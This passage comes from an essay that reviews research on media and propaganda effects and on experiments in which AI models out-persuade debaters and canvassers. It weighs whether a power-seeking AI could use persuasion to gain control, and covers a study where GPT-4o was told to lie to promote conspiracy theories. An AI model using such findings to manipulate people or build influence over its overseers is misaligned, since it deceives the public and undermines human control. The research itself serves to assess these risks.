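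They then built a model in which viewers' politics drift toward those of the channels they watch. In the model, watching a channel for one hour a week for a year closes just over 5 percent of the gap between the viewer's politics and the channel's. At that rate, ten years would close about 40 percent of the gap if the channel's slant stayed the same and nothing else changed the viewer's mind.

In the model, removing Fox News would have lowered the Republican presidential vote share by 0.46 percentage points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect grew because more people watched and the channel became more conservative. The 2008 effect is more than ten times what Sides and colleagues estimate for an extreme swing in presidential advertising. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that the effect was larger than expected.

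The later estimates are much less reliable than the one for 2000, which two methods support. They extrapolate from a few extra minutes of viewing to the loss of a whole channel. The model also assumes that a channel never repels anyone who watches it. The same method found no clear effect for MSNBC, a rival channel that moved to the left after 2006, so owning a channel does not guarantee influence.

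A partisan channel can influence people who disagree with it only if they watch. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, argue that a channel's nonpolitical attractions can get people into the habit of watching even when they don't fully share its slant. In an earlier experiment, in September 2020, the two researchers divided 763 Fox viewers into two groups and offered 304 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead (*Changing the channel*, Yale Alumni Magazine). These viewers watched CNN for an average of 5.8 hours a week.

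After a month, they were 6 percentage points more likely than the others to believe that foreign countries had handled Covid-19 better than the United States, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail, according to the Washington Examiner's *All the news that partisans want to watch*. They also judged Donald Trump somewhat more harshly, but they did not become liberals. Broockman and Kalla attribute the changes to "partisan coverage filtering", in which a channel reports the facts that suit its side and leaves out the rest. The Columbia Journalism Review quotes Kalla as saying that CNN does this too, and that Fox had covered a set of Middle East peace agreements about fifteen times as much as CNN had.

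These effects are large for committed partisans, but the same people paid and surveyed the participants. The participants went back to Fox when the payments stopped. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn from a channel they dislike, but seldom choose to watch it.

### Controlling the state

Radio-Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) was a Rwandan radio station that extremists from the Hutu majority set up in 1993. After the president's assassination in April 1994, extremists seized the government and began to exterminate the Tutsi minority. RTLM in effect spoke for the new government. It called for the killing of Tutsi and made clear that the authorities would not punish the killers. At least 500,000 Tutsi had died by the end of July. Few Rwandans read newspapers or had a television, so most got their news from the radio, though some could also hear the rebels' station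 and foreign broadcasters.

Rwanda's hills blocked the signal of RTLM, a radio station that called for genocide, in some villages but not others. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, compared reception in each village with the number of people later prosecuted for violence there. Where coverage was one standard deviation higher, participation was 12 to 13 percent higher. A second station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect.

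Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that broadcasts by the radio station RTLM led about 51,000 people to take part in the Rwandan genocide, roughly a tenth of the perpetrators. About 22,000 of these people joined or helped militias, most of them because neighbouring villages had reception rather than because their own did. This suggests that the broadcasts persuaded a few people, who then recruited others in person.

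The political scientist Scott Straus doubts that radio was a main cause of the Rwandan genocide. His *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* reports a survey of 210 convicted perpetrators from 15 prisons. About 85 percent of those who answered the question said that radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the most important reason. Most said that officials, local leaders or groups of violent men had recruited them face to face. Most of the killing took place in April, but the most extreme surviving broadcasts date from mid-May onward. Prisoners may lie, but those looking for an excuse would probably exaggerate radio's influence.

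The two accounts are closer than they look. If 15 percent of perpetrators blamed radio, it is not surprising that radio caused a tenth of participation. People drawn in through Yanagizawa-Drott's indirect effect would also have experienced it as face-to-face recruitment. Straus's larger claim is that broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence, and the political science site Good Authority points out that an estimate of this kind can't disprove that claim. Straus still described the effects as "marginal and conditional" in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019).

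Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that Yanagizawa-Drott measured where the signal reached, not who listened. By this measure about 20 percent of people had reception, but 34 percent of households owned a radio. Farmers may have carried theirs up to hillside fields, where reception was better, in which case villages differed less in listening than in reception. This alone would not make the estimate too high, because the same difference in violence would then have come from a smaller difference in listening.

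Danning reports two other findings that are more damaging. Nyseth Brehm analysed the same data by larger districts and found no significant link between reception and killing. When Danning used the original model to predict violence in villages held back from the analysis, including reception did not improve the predictions. The true share may therefore be well below a tenth.

The Nazi government had far more control than RTLM's founders did. Between 1933 and 1945 it put racial ideology into every school subject and made children join the Hitler Youth. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for lasting effects in 1996 and 2006 surveys of about 5,300 Germans in 264 towns, which included questions about Jews. They defined a committed anti-Semite as someone who gave one of the two most extreme answers to each of three questions, such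 as whether Jews have too much influence in the world.

About 10 percent of people born in the 1930s met this definition of a committed anti-Semite, compared with 3.6 percent of people born in other decades. After adjustment for education and other characteristics, the difference was 5.8 percentage points. If Nazi indoctrination caused the whole difference, it made committed anti-Semites of about 6 percent of the people who would not otherwise have become one. That is close to the persuasion rate for ballot measures, but those campaigns asked for one vote within a few weeks, whereas this was an extreme belief that had lasted half a century in a country that officially condemned it.

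Voigtländer and Voth compared generations, and people born in the 1930s also lived through bombing and defeat as children, which may have shaped their views too. It is also puzzling that men born in the 1920s, who spent longer in Nazi institutions, were no more likely than usual to be committed anti-Semites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most fanatical of these men died in the war, many as volunteers in the Waffen-SS. As evidence, they show that fewer men of that age survived in places with more anti-Semitic activity, and that women born in the 1920s were more likely than usual to be committed anti-Semites.

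The increase was no greater in towns with more radios, cinema seats or Nazi party members. Voigtländer and Voth therefore attribute most of the increase to schools and youth organizations. These operated everywhere, so comparing towns cannot test their effect directly.

### Are people hard to fool?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us think. Like Barnes, he thinks evolution gave us a defence against manipulation, which he calls open vigilance. People check a message against what they already believe, consider the reasons for it, and judge whether the speaker is competent and means them well. They usually reject a message that fails these checks.

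On this view, mass persuaders do badly because they are strangers who can't earn each listener's trust or answer their objections. They appear to succeed when they repeat what listeners already think or give them an excuse for what they already want to do. Danning cites an earlier review by Mercier, which found that propaganda mostly moves people already disposed to agree. For example, Adena and colleagues found that Nazi radio increased denunciations of Jews in places with a history of anti-Semitism and reduced them in places without one.

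The studies of advertising and of Russian accounts on Twitter fit Mercier's thesis easily, but the evidence on Fox News fits it less well. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, watching three extra minutes of Fox a week in 2000 made a typical Democrat 0.6 percentage points more likely to vote Republican and had almost no effect on a typical Republican. This difference is partly due to the model's assumption that a channel most influences the viewers whose views are furthest from its own, and Republicans had little room to move. But in the experiment with CNN, people also changed their minds in a direction that went against their political leanings.

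Vigilance cannot protect people from omissions. A viewer may check every report on a channel, find each one true, and still end up with a false picture because of what the channel left out. Mercier could reply that the viewers in the experiment behaved sensibly, since they adjusted their opinions modestly when they learned something new. That is a fair defence of their reasoning, but sensible reasoning gives people little protection if one persuader chooses all the facts they hear.

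Children are a harder test, because they have few beliefs to check a lesson against and good reason to trust a teacher. Voigtländer and Voth's results partly support Mercier, because the increase in committed anti-Semitism was larger where anti-Semitic parties had won more votes between 1890 and 1912, long before the Nazis. Voth told The Jerusalem Post (2015) that indoctrination has to be compatible with "something people already believe".

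However, their estimates also imply an increase of about 4.3 pp among people born in the 1930s in towns where those parties had won no votes, compared with about 8.3 pp where they had won a tenth of the vote. Earlier prejudice roughly doubled the effect but was not necessary for it. Some of the towns with no votes had no anti-Semitic candidates, so they may have been more prejudiced than their vote shares suggest. Even so, Mercier's thesis seems to describe adults with several sources of information better than children with one. Still, about nine in ten of the children did not become committed anti-Semites by this strict definition.

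### Changing behaviour without changing beliefs

Propaganda can change what people do without changing what they think is right or true. RTLM's listeners learned that the government would not punish them for killing their neighbours or taking those neighbours' property. Someone who already wanted a neighbour's land could act on that news without changing their opinion of the Tutsi. DellaVigna and Gentzkow exclude payment and coercion from their definition of persuasion, and part of RTLM's effect resembles both.

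Straus argues that the broadcasts also showed who held power. Hardliners controlled important army units and the militias, and a belligerent radio station made their dominance obvious to officials who might have resisted. The hardliners did have the weapons, so people who concluded that resistance was hopeless had reason to go along with the killing. Broadcasts like these add to power that already exists, and they would do little for a persuader who had none.

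A message can also work by showing people that others agree. Suppose everyone in a village privately dislikes a ruler, but each person will protest only if half the others do. Nobody protests, because nobody knows how the others feel. If a broadcast reveals the shared dislike, and everyone knows that everyone else heard it, the whole village may protest. An experiment would then record a persuasion rate of 100 percent, although no one's view of the ruler had changed.

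This makes high persuasion rates poor evidence of skill when the outcome is behaviour. It also suggests that a persuader could gain by making it look as if many people agree, which is much easier than faking an army. The Russian accounts pretended to be ordinary Americans but seem to have gained little from it, perhaps because their audience could see so many real Americans.

### Skill and control of a channel

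The larger effects in these studies depended heavily on control over what people heard. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that cable news could influence elections much more if one owner controlled all the channels, even though the people on them would be no more persuasive. Nazi teachers differed in talent, but they all taught the same ideology to pupils who had to attend.

This evidence partly supports the sceptic. A government can indoctrinate children because it already holds power, so a human-level AI could not begin by copying the Nazis. It would first need an audience, and people with other sources of information would be free to stop listening. But the evidence also counts against the idea that human minds set a fixed and very low limit on persuasion. An AI that gained control of schools or news by some other means could use ordinary persuasive skill to strengthen its position.

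Persuaders without state power have also built audiences quickly. By 2000, four years after its launch, Fox News had a weekly audience half the size of CNN's. RTLM became Rwanda's most popular station within about a year, helped by pop music, gossip and phone-in shows. Attracting people is a different skill from changing their minds, and it may be easier for an AI, since people could come to it every day for help or company without any interest in its politics.

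## Is AI more persuasive than skilled people?

The sceptic's argument concerns an AI that persuades about as well as people do, and for several years experiments suggested that real systems did. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarizes a 2023 meta-analysis in which Huang and Wang pooled 121 experiments with about 54,000 participants and found that AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) concluded that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would mainly let campaigns produce messages cheaply "at a roughly human level".

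Newer experiments have overturned that judgement for typed conversation. In a series that ended in May 2026, AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers who had time to prepare and competed for cash prizes.

### From a tie to a lead

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that each compared a language model directly with people. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), which is effectively a tie.

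That average reflects older systems and simpler tasks. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and five of their twelve estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In seven of the twelve, the AI wrote a single message and could not answer the reader's objections. One study supplied nearly half of the participants.

The results also varied between studies by much more than chance would explain. When Hölbling and colleagues accounted for model, topic and format together, AI did about half a standard deviation better in conversations than in single messages. But a formula with five adjustable terms will fit almost any twelve estimates fairly well, and this one also implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4. The researchers also advise caution about it.

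A cleaner test keeps the setting the same and changes the AI. Joshua Kalla, whose work with Broockman found almost no effect of campaign contact in general elections, helped compare an older version of the chatbot Claude with human campaign videos. His team found no significant difference in persuasiveness. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) describes a similar experiment from August 2025 that tested newer models from four companies on 12,988 participants.

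One question was whether immigrants living in the United States illegally should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. A 30 to 60 second video of a human advocate raised the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points, while a conversation with a chatbot raised it by 20.3 points. All four models did better than the video, with Claude having the largest effect and Grok, made by xAI, the smallest.

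On a second question, chatbots that argued against a higher minimum wage shifted opinion by 13.6 percentage points, compared with an estimated 5.9 points for a human video. The human figure is less certain because the video failed to play in the new experiment, so Chen and colleagues had to adjust a result from their earlier one.

Both comparisons also gave the AI more time. A typical conversation lasted seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote about 600 words. These comparisons are the relevant ones for a campaign choosing between a chatbot and an advertisement, but they can't show that the AI argued better than a person would have in the same conversation.

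### Debaters, canvassers and crowd workers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments that gave people and AI the same persuasion task, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

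The researchers recruited three groups of skilled persuaders. They ran a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 members of the public and invited back roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

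The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, and £10 extra for the best tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | £24 an hour, after 13 practice conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
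| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, with a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, with three weeks' notice and 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, coached | £30 an hour, with 8 more hours on a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Every group except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The selected laypeople and the debaters also earned an average of £8 to £10 per conversation, depending on how well they did relative to the AI.

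The coaching tool let the debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, too little to distinguish from zero. They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after. The 4.6 in the table is smaller than 6.0 because it averages the AI's results over three experiments.

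The human persuaders differed little from one another. The researchers estimated an effect for each of 275 people, and the highest was 9.9 points, four below the AI's average in the same experiments. The standard deviation of people's effects within a group was about 0.7 points. Because each person held few conversations, the researchers adjusted extreme results toward the group's average. Even without that adjustment, no more people outperformed the AI than would be expected by chance.

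The AI therefore probably did not win only because a few poor performers lowered the human average. The experiments could still have missed people with a rare gift for persuasion. If one person in 100,000 had the charisma of a great demagogue, a sample of 275 people would almost certainly include none, and the experiments left out successful politicians, salespeople and negotiators.

All the effects, for both people and AI, are far larger than those of real campaigns. Among listeners who began opposed, 48 percent ended up in favour after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person. One reason the effects are so large is that the debaters had voted for positions they expected to argue well. Another is that the listeners had signed up for paid surveys and gave the conversation their attention. The questions were also about policy and carried no candidate's party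 label, so they resemble ballot measures, where campaigns also persuade more people.

### Speed and the number of claims

Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI replied almost instantly with 294 words. To test how much this mattered, the researchers limited some of the AI's replies to roughly the debaters' length and delayed them by about as long as a debater took. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

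The researchers' explanation is that a conversation persuades more when it contains more checkable factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between people and AI.

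Listeners' ratings support the same conclusion. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only about half as much.

If this explanation is right, it also suggests that an AI that won only by supplying more facts could beat every human and still fall well short of superpersuasion. The researchers plotted persuasion against the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37, about 1.6 doublings, came with 4.2 more points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. At that rate, an AI would need five more doublings to raise its effect from 13 points to 26. That would be nearly 1,200 claims in a single conversation, more than anyone could read in 14 minutes.

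However, the experiment doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, because slowing the AI changed the length of its messages, the listener's waiting time and the number of claims at once. The researchers also can't tell whether each claim adds a little, whether a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular listener, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

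Chen and colleagues' experiments fit the claim-density account less well. Some of their chatbots were told to rely on information, and others got no advice on how to persuade. In the second experiment, in November 2025, the instruction seemed to help Claude and Grok a little but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Conversations in which the chatbot urged the listener to do something specific, such as calling a state representative, were much more persuasive, though a chatbot may make such suggestions mainly to people who are already being persuaded.

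*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude with paid human persuaders in a quiz and linked part of Claude's advantage to emphatic wording. In the contest with the debaters, the AI used fewer emphatic words than its human opponents and still won. The evidence that AI can out-argue people in text is therefore much stronger than the evidence about why it can.

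The claims don't have to be true to persuade. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number did, and listeners were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when more of the claims were false. This fits poorly with Mercier's view that people check a message before they accept it. Someone who is given 37 claims about a policy in 14 minutes has little chance to check them.

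The typed format may also have handicapped the humans. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, counting the time they spent reading their partner's messages, and most people can talk several times as fast. In a spoken conversation, a person could present many more facts, while the AI would have to slow down to a pace a listener could follow.

### Ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers recontacted the participants, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policy rated the same positions again. About ten months had passed since the conversation for most of them, and about five months for the rest.

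| | Right after the conversation (points) | 5 to 10 months later (points) | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About a seventh of the AI's effect remained, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points was small but unlikely to be due to chance. This is good evidence that some people really changed their minds, since a participant who only wanted to please the researchers would have little reason to give the same answer most of a year later.

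Months later, the AI's conversations still had an effect of 1.9 points. That is larger than the 0.8 points by which the average advertisement in the 2020 presidential race moved opinion immediately after viewing, according to Hewitt and colleagues' archive, although opinions about a policy are easier to change than a choice of president. But the conversations had lost six-sevenths of their original effect, so an AI that wanted to keep a population on its side would have to keep talking to people. The experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or weaken.

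### Candidates and conspiracy theories

Other researchers have measured how much AI can shift opinions that should be harder to change. Their experiments had no human persuaders, so they don't show whether a person could match the AI.

*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. Two months before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a scale from 0 to 100. Waldron reports that the chatbot for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward him, while Polskie Radio reports a figure of 2.3 from one of the researchers. About a third of the overall effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*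 (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

The chatbots moved opponents by about 10 points before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. David Rand, a senior author, says in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that roughly one in ten respondents in those countries switched their stated vote. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift came among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs.

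Human campaigns also do better on ballot measures than in presidential elections, and American presidential voters seem to be hard for AI to persuade too. The 3.9-point effect is still about four times that of campaign advertisements tested in earlier elections. Chen and colleagues warn against comparing AI results with human results from other experiments, because participants and settings differ, and a three-round conversation also takes longer than watching an advertisement.

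Belief in conspiracy theories is another hard case, since believers can treat contrary evidence as part of the plot. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked believers to describe a theory and their reasons for accepting it, then had GPT-4 Turbo answer those reasons. Belief fell by about 20 percent, and the effect was still there two months later. These figures need some care because the study's page in the Dryad data archive gained files labelled as a correction in September 2026. The page now lists 2,044 believers in the main analyses, compared with 2,190 in the original abstract.

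The effect doesn't seem to depend on special trust in machines. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some participants that they were talking to an expert and others that it was an AI. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, with no significant difference between the two groups. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* concludes that its chatbots succeeded even though participants saw them as AI, which suggests that the label may even have been a disadvantage.

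AI can also spread conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) chose people who were unsure about a theory and told GPT-4o to argue for or against it, with permission to lie. In their first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. About a quarter of its claims for the theory were plainly false.

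The truth did have some advantages. Arguments against a theory were more than twice as likely as arguments for it to move someone by 40 points or more. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief dropped by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points and did not significantly weaken the arguments against the theory. So an AI that lies can persuade people while nobody answers it, but it could lose all its gains once they hear a good reply.

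A further experiment tested AI persuasion when few facts were available. In the days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, Costello, Rabb and colleagues recruited people who suspected a plot (*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, 2026). Almost nothing was publicly known about the gunman's motives. A conversation with an AI still reduced belief by 7.0 points compared with a chat about something else, and by 5.6 points compared with reading a list of the known facts. The result was similar after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

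In the Trump conversations, the AI relied less on evidence than it did in debates about older theories. It asked more open questions and more often advised people to wait until more was known. Claim density can't easily explain this success, which suggests that AI has other ways to persuade when it lacks facts.

The evidence is mixed on whether these conversations made people more sceptical of later theories. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had talked with the AI about the first attempt were less likely to believe that the truth would stay hidden. A follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no effect on beliefs about a new attack on a church, although belief in conspiracies in general was about 3 points lower.

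### From opinions to actions

Someone who wants power needs people to do things, and agreement doesn't always lead to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, they had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organization behind the petition.

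In the first experiment, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, which used new strategies and new participants, the increase was 19.7 points. The conversations in the first experiment also raised the average donation to the organization by 8 pence. When people were asked to do something more tedious, clicking on the screen up to 100 times to raise money, the gain was only 2.3 clicks, and that result depended heavily on one of the eight petitions.

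The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight strategies. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. A mixture of all the strategies collected the most signatures.

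These correlations compare versions of the AI, not individual people. The strategies also raised the signing rate by similar amounts, from 16.2 to 23.7 pp, so a weak relationship would have been hard to detect. Part of the explanation for the pattern is that the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathized with it. Much of the effect on action was therefore mobilization. An AI could add active members to a movement without converting many opponents, and success at changing minds is a poor guide to how well it would do this.

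AI also beat professionals at raising money. In the fourth experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6, which was told to explain what a donation would achieve, increased it by 21.3 pence.

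Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher than with the canvassers. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI's nor the canvassers' earlier appeals had a detectable effect on what participants did with it.

### Above human level, below superpersuasion

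In typed conversations between strangers, AI is now more persuasive than the best people researchers have managed to recruit. Its effect was about 1.4 times that of the coached debaters and about 2.7 times that of random laypeople. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. Companies have since released more capable models, so the lead may have grown.

The sceptic can accept all this and still hold that a multiple of a small effect is small. Suppose a human canvasser's persuasion rate is 2 percent and the AI's is two or three times as high. In an evenly divided country, one conversation with every person would gain the AI's side 2 or 3 percentage points, compared with 1 for human canvassers. That would decide many elections, but it is far short of superpersuasion. Even in the contest with the debaters, about half of the people who initially opposed the AI's position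 did not end up supporting it.

It is unknown whether AI would keep its lead outside text conversations. Canvassers usually work face to face, where they can use their voice, appearance and sense of the other person's mood. Recent research gives some reason to doubt that these advantages matter much. Political messages on video have been only slightly more persuasive than the same kind of message in text, and skilled listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. But neither result comes from comparing an AI with a person when both are speaking.

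A larger gap is that the human persuaders were all strangers to their listeners. People often take advice from a friend or a doctor that they would ignore from anyone else. An AI that has talked with someone every day for a year might gain that kind of influence, as Barnes's companion bot would, but the user might already trust a spouse or a colleague more. An experiment with one short conversation can't settle this, however large its sample.

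The researchers also measured actions that required little sacrifice, such as giving up part of a £1 bonus or signing a petition. An AI seeking power might instead need someone to break the law, hand over access to a computer system or risk their life for a cause. The only task that took even mild effort, clicking a screen for charity, produced one of the least reliable effects.

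## Does persuasion grow stronger with personalization and larger models?

A campaign advertisement gives millions of people the same message. If each person would respond strongly to a different message, any single one will suit only a few, so its average effect will be small even though everyone is persuadable. A persuader who tailored the message to each person might do far better. Human campaigns can't afford to write a separate appeal for every voter, but an AI can do it for almost no money.

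Personalization, which campaigns call microtargeting, means fitting a message to what the persuader knows about the individual. It can raise the average effect only if people differ in which message moves them most and the persuader can predict those differences.

### When fitting the message helps

Suppose a persuader has two messages, one about cost and one about fairness, and the public is split into two equal groups. The table shows how many points each message moves each group in two imaginary cases.

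| | Cost message | Fairness message |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1, younger people | 5 | 1 |
| Case 1, older people | 1 | 5 |
| Case 2, younger people | 5 | 3 |
| Case 2, older people | 3 | 1 |

In case 1, sending either message to everyone gains (5 + 1)/2 = 3 points on average. Sending each group its better message gains 5, so targeting increases the effect by two-thirds. In case 2, the cost message is better for both groups, so sending it to everyone gains (5 + 3)/2 = 4 points and targeting adds nothing. Younger people are easier to persuade in case 2, but that doesn't help a persuader choose a message for them.

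The benefit of targeting depends as much on predicting which message will work on each person as on how much people's responses differ. If the persuader in case 1 picks the right message for a share p of the public, the average gain is 5p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 4p. The gain is 4 points if p is 75 percent and 3 points if p is 50 percent. One message for everyone also gains 3 points, so targeting does worse than that if p is below 50 percent. A longer message could also make both arguments, in which case targeting would add less.

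Real audiences seem to resemble case 2 more than case 1. Most political messages, like the campaign advertisements that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested, move different groups of people by similar amounts. But averages can hide exceptions. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* cites a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect on turnout but did affect particular groups.

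### Experiments with tailored messages

Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) measured how much a campaign could gain by choosing among ready-made advertisements. According to MIT News' *Study*, they first showed many videos about an immigration bill or a universal basic income to more than 23,000 people. They used the results to fit a statistical model of which videos worked on which kinds of people. In a second phase, more than 5,000 participants each saw the video that had done best overall, a random one, or the one the model chose for them.

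Choosing a video by a single trait, such as party, was up to 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the best video. Using more traits, up to four, added nothing. The advantage varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign. David Rand, one of the researchers, concluded that targeting is often worth doing but is "clearly not mind control".

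An AI can write a new message for each person instead of choosing from a list. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested such messages on 8,587 Americans, who first reported ten facts about themselves, including age, occupation, party and ideology. GPT-4 then wrote messages of about 200 words, each on one of four policies. Some participants read a message tailored to one to nine of their own traits, some read one tailored to traits they didn't have, and others read a generic message.

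The generic messages moved opinion by 6.20 points on average, the correctly tailored ones by 4.83 and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. Chance could explain the gap between the generic and correctly tailored messages, but there was no sign that tailoring helped. On sanctions against China, tailoring seems to have made the messages less persuasive, as the tailored ones moved opinion by 7.3 points and the generic ones by 11.9. Messages based on nine traits did no better than messages based on one.

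Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument for a policy may depend little on who reads it. GPT-4 may also have been wrong about what different groups believe, or it may have reduced each group to its most common opinion and written something that read like a stereotype. They don't think they have shown that personalization fails, and in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) they expect it to show an advantage in other experiments and with better models.

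*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) added conversation to the comparison. In two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, GPT-4 argued against participants' views on immigration or on whether schoolteachers should share their political opinions. Some participants read a generic message, some read a tailored one, and others had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a therapy technique that draws out a person's own reasons for changing.

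Most of these approaches moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points. Neither tailoring nor conversation clearly improved on the generic message, and motivational interviewing was often the weakest. The experiments could detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they could have missed a smaller advantage.

Other experiments suggest that personalization makes messages more persuasive. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4, given some demographic facts about the person it was debating, was more persuasive than a human debater about two-thirds of the time. It also describes four studies by Sandra Matz and colleagues in which messages that ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles did better than messages that weren't personalized. Earlier work by Matz had reported that appeals matched to personality substantially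 changed behaviour.

Across four studies, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also found a small but consistent benefit from matching political advertisements to people's personalities. Its simulation implies that perfect matching, compared with a typical mismatch, would persuade about 2,490 more people in every 100,000. Here "persuaded" means that someone rated the advertisement above the midpoint of a persuasiveness scale, which is much easier to achieve than changing a vote. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), matched advertisements still did better when pop-ups told people that an advertisement might be targeted at them.

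Meguellati and colleagues ran two experiments comparing product advertisements made by AI and by human experts. In the first, the advertisements were tailored to people high in openness or neuroticism, and 400 participants preferred the AI's version 51.1 percent of the time, effectively a tie. In the second, the advertisements used appeals meant to work on anyone, such as authority and scarcity, and 800 participants preferred the AI's version 59.1 percent of the time. So the AI beat the experts only when it wasn't personalizing. However, the two experiments used different kinds of advertisement, and neither compared a tailored advertisement with a generic one, so they provide little evidence about which works better.

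### Why the results disagree

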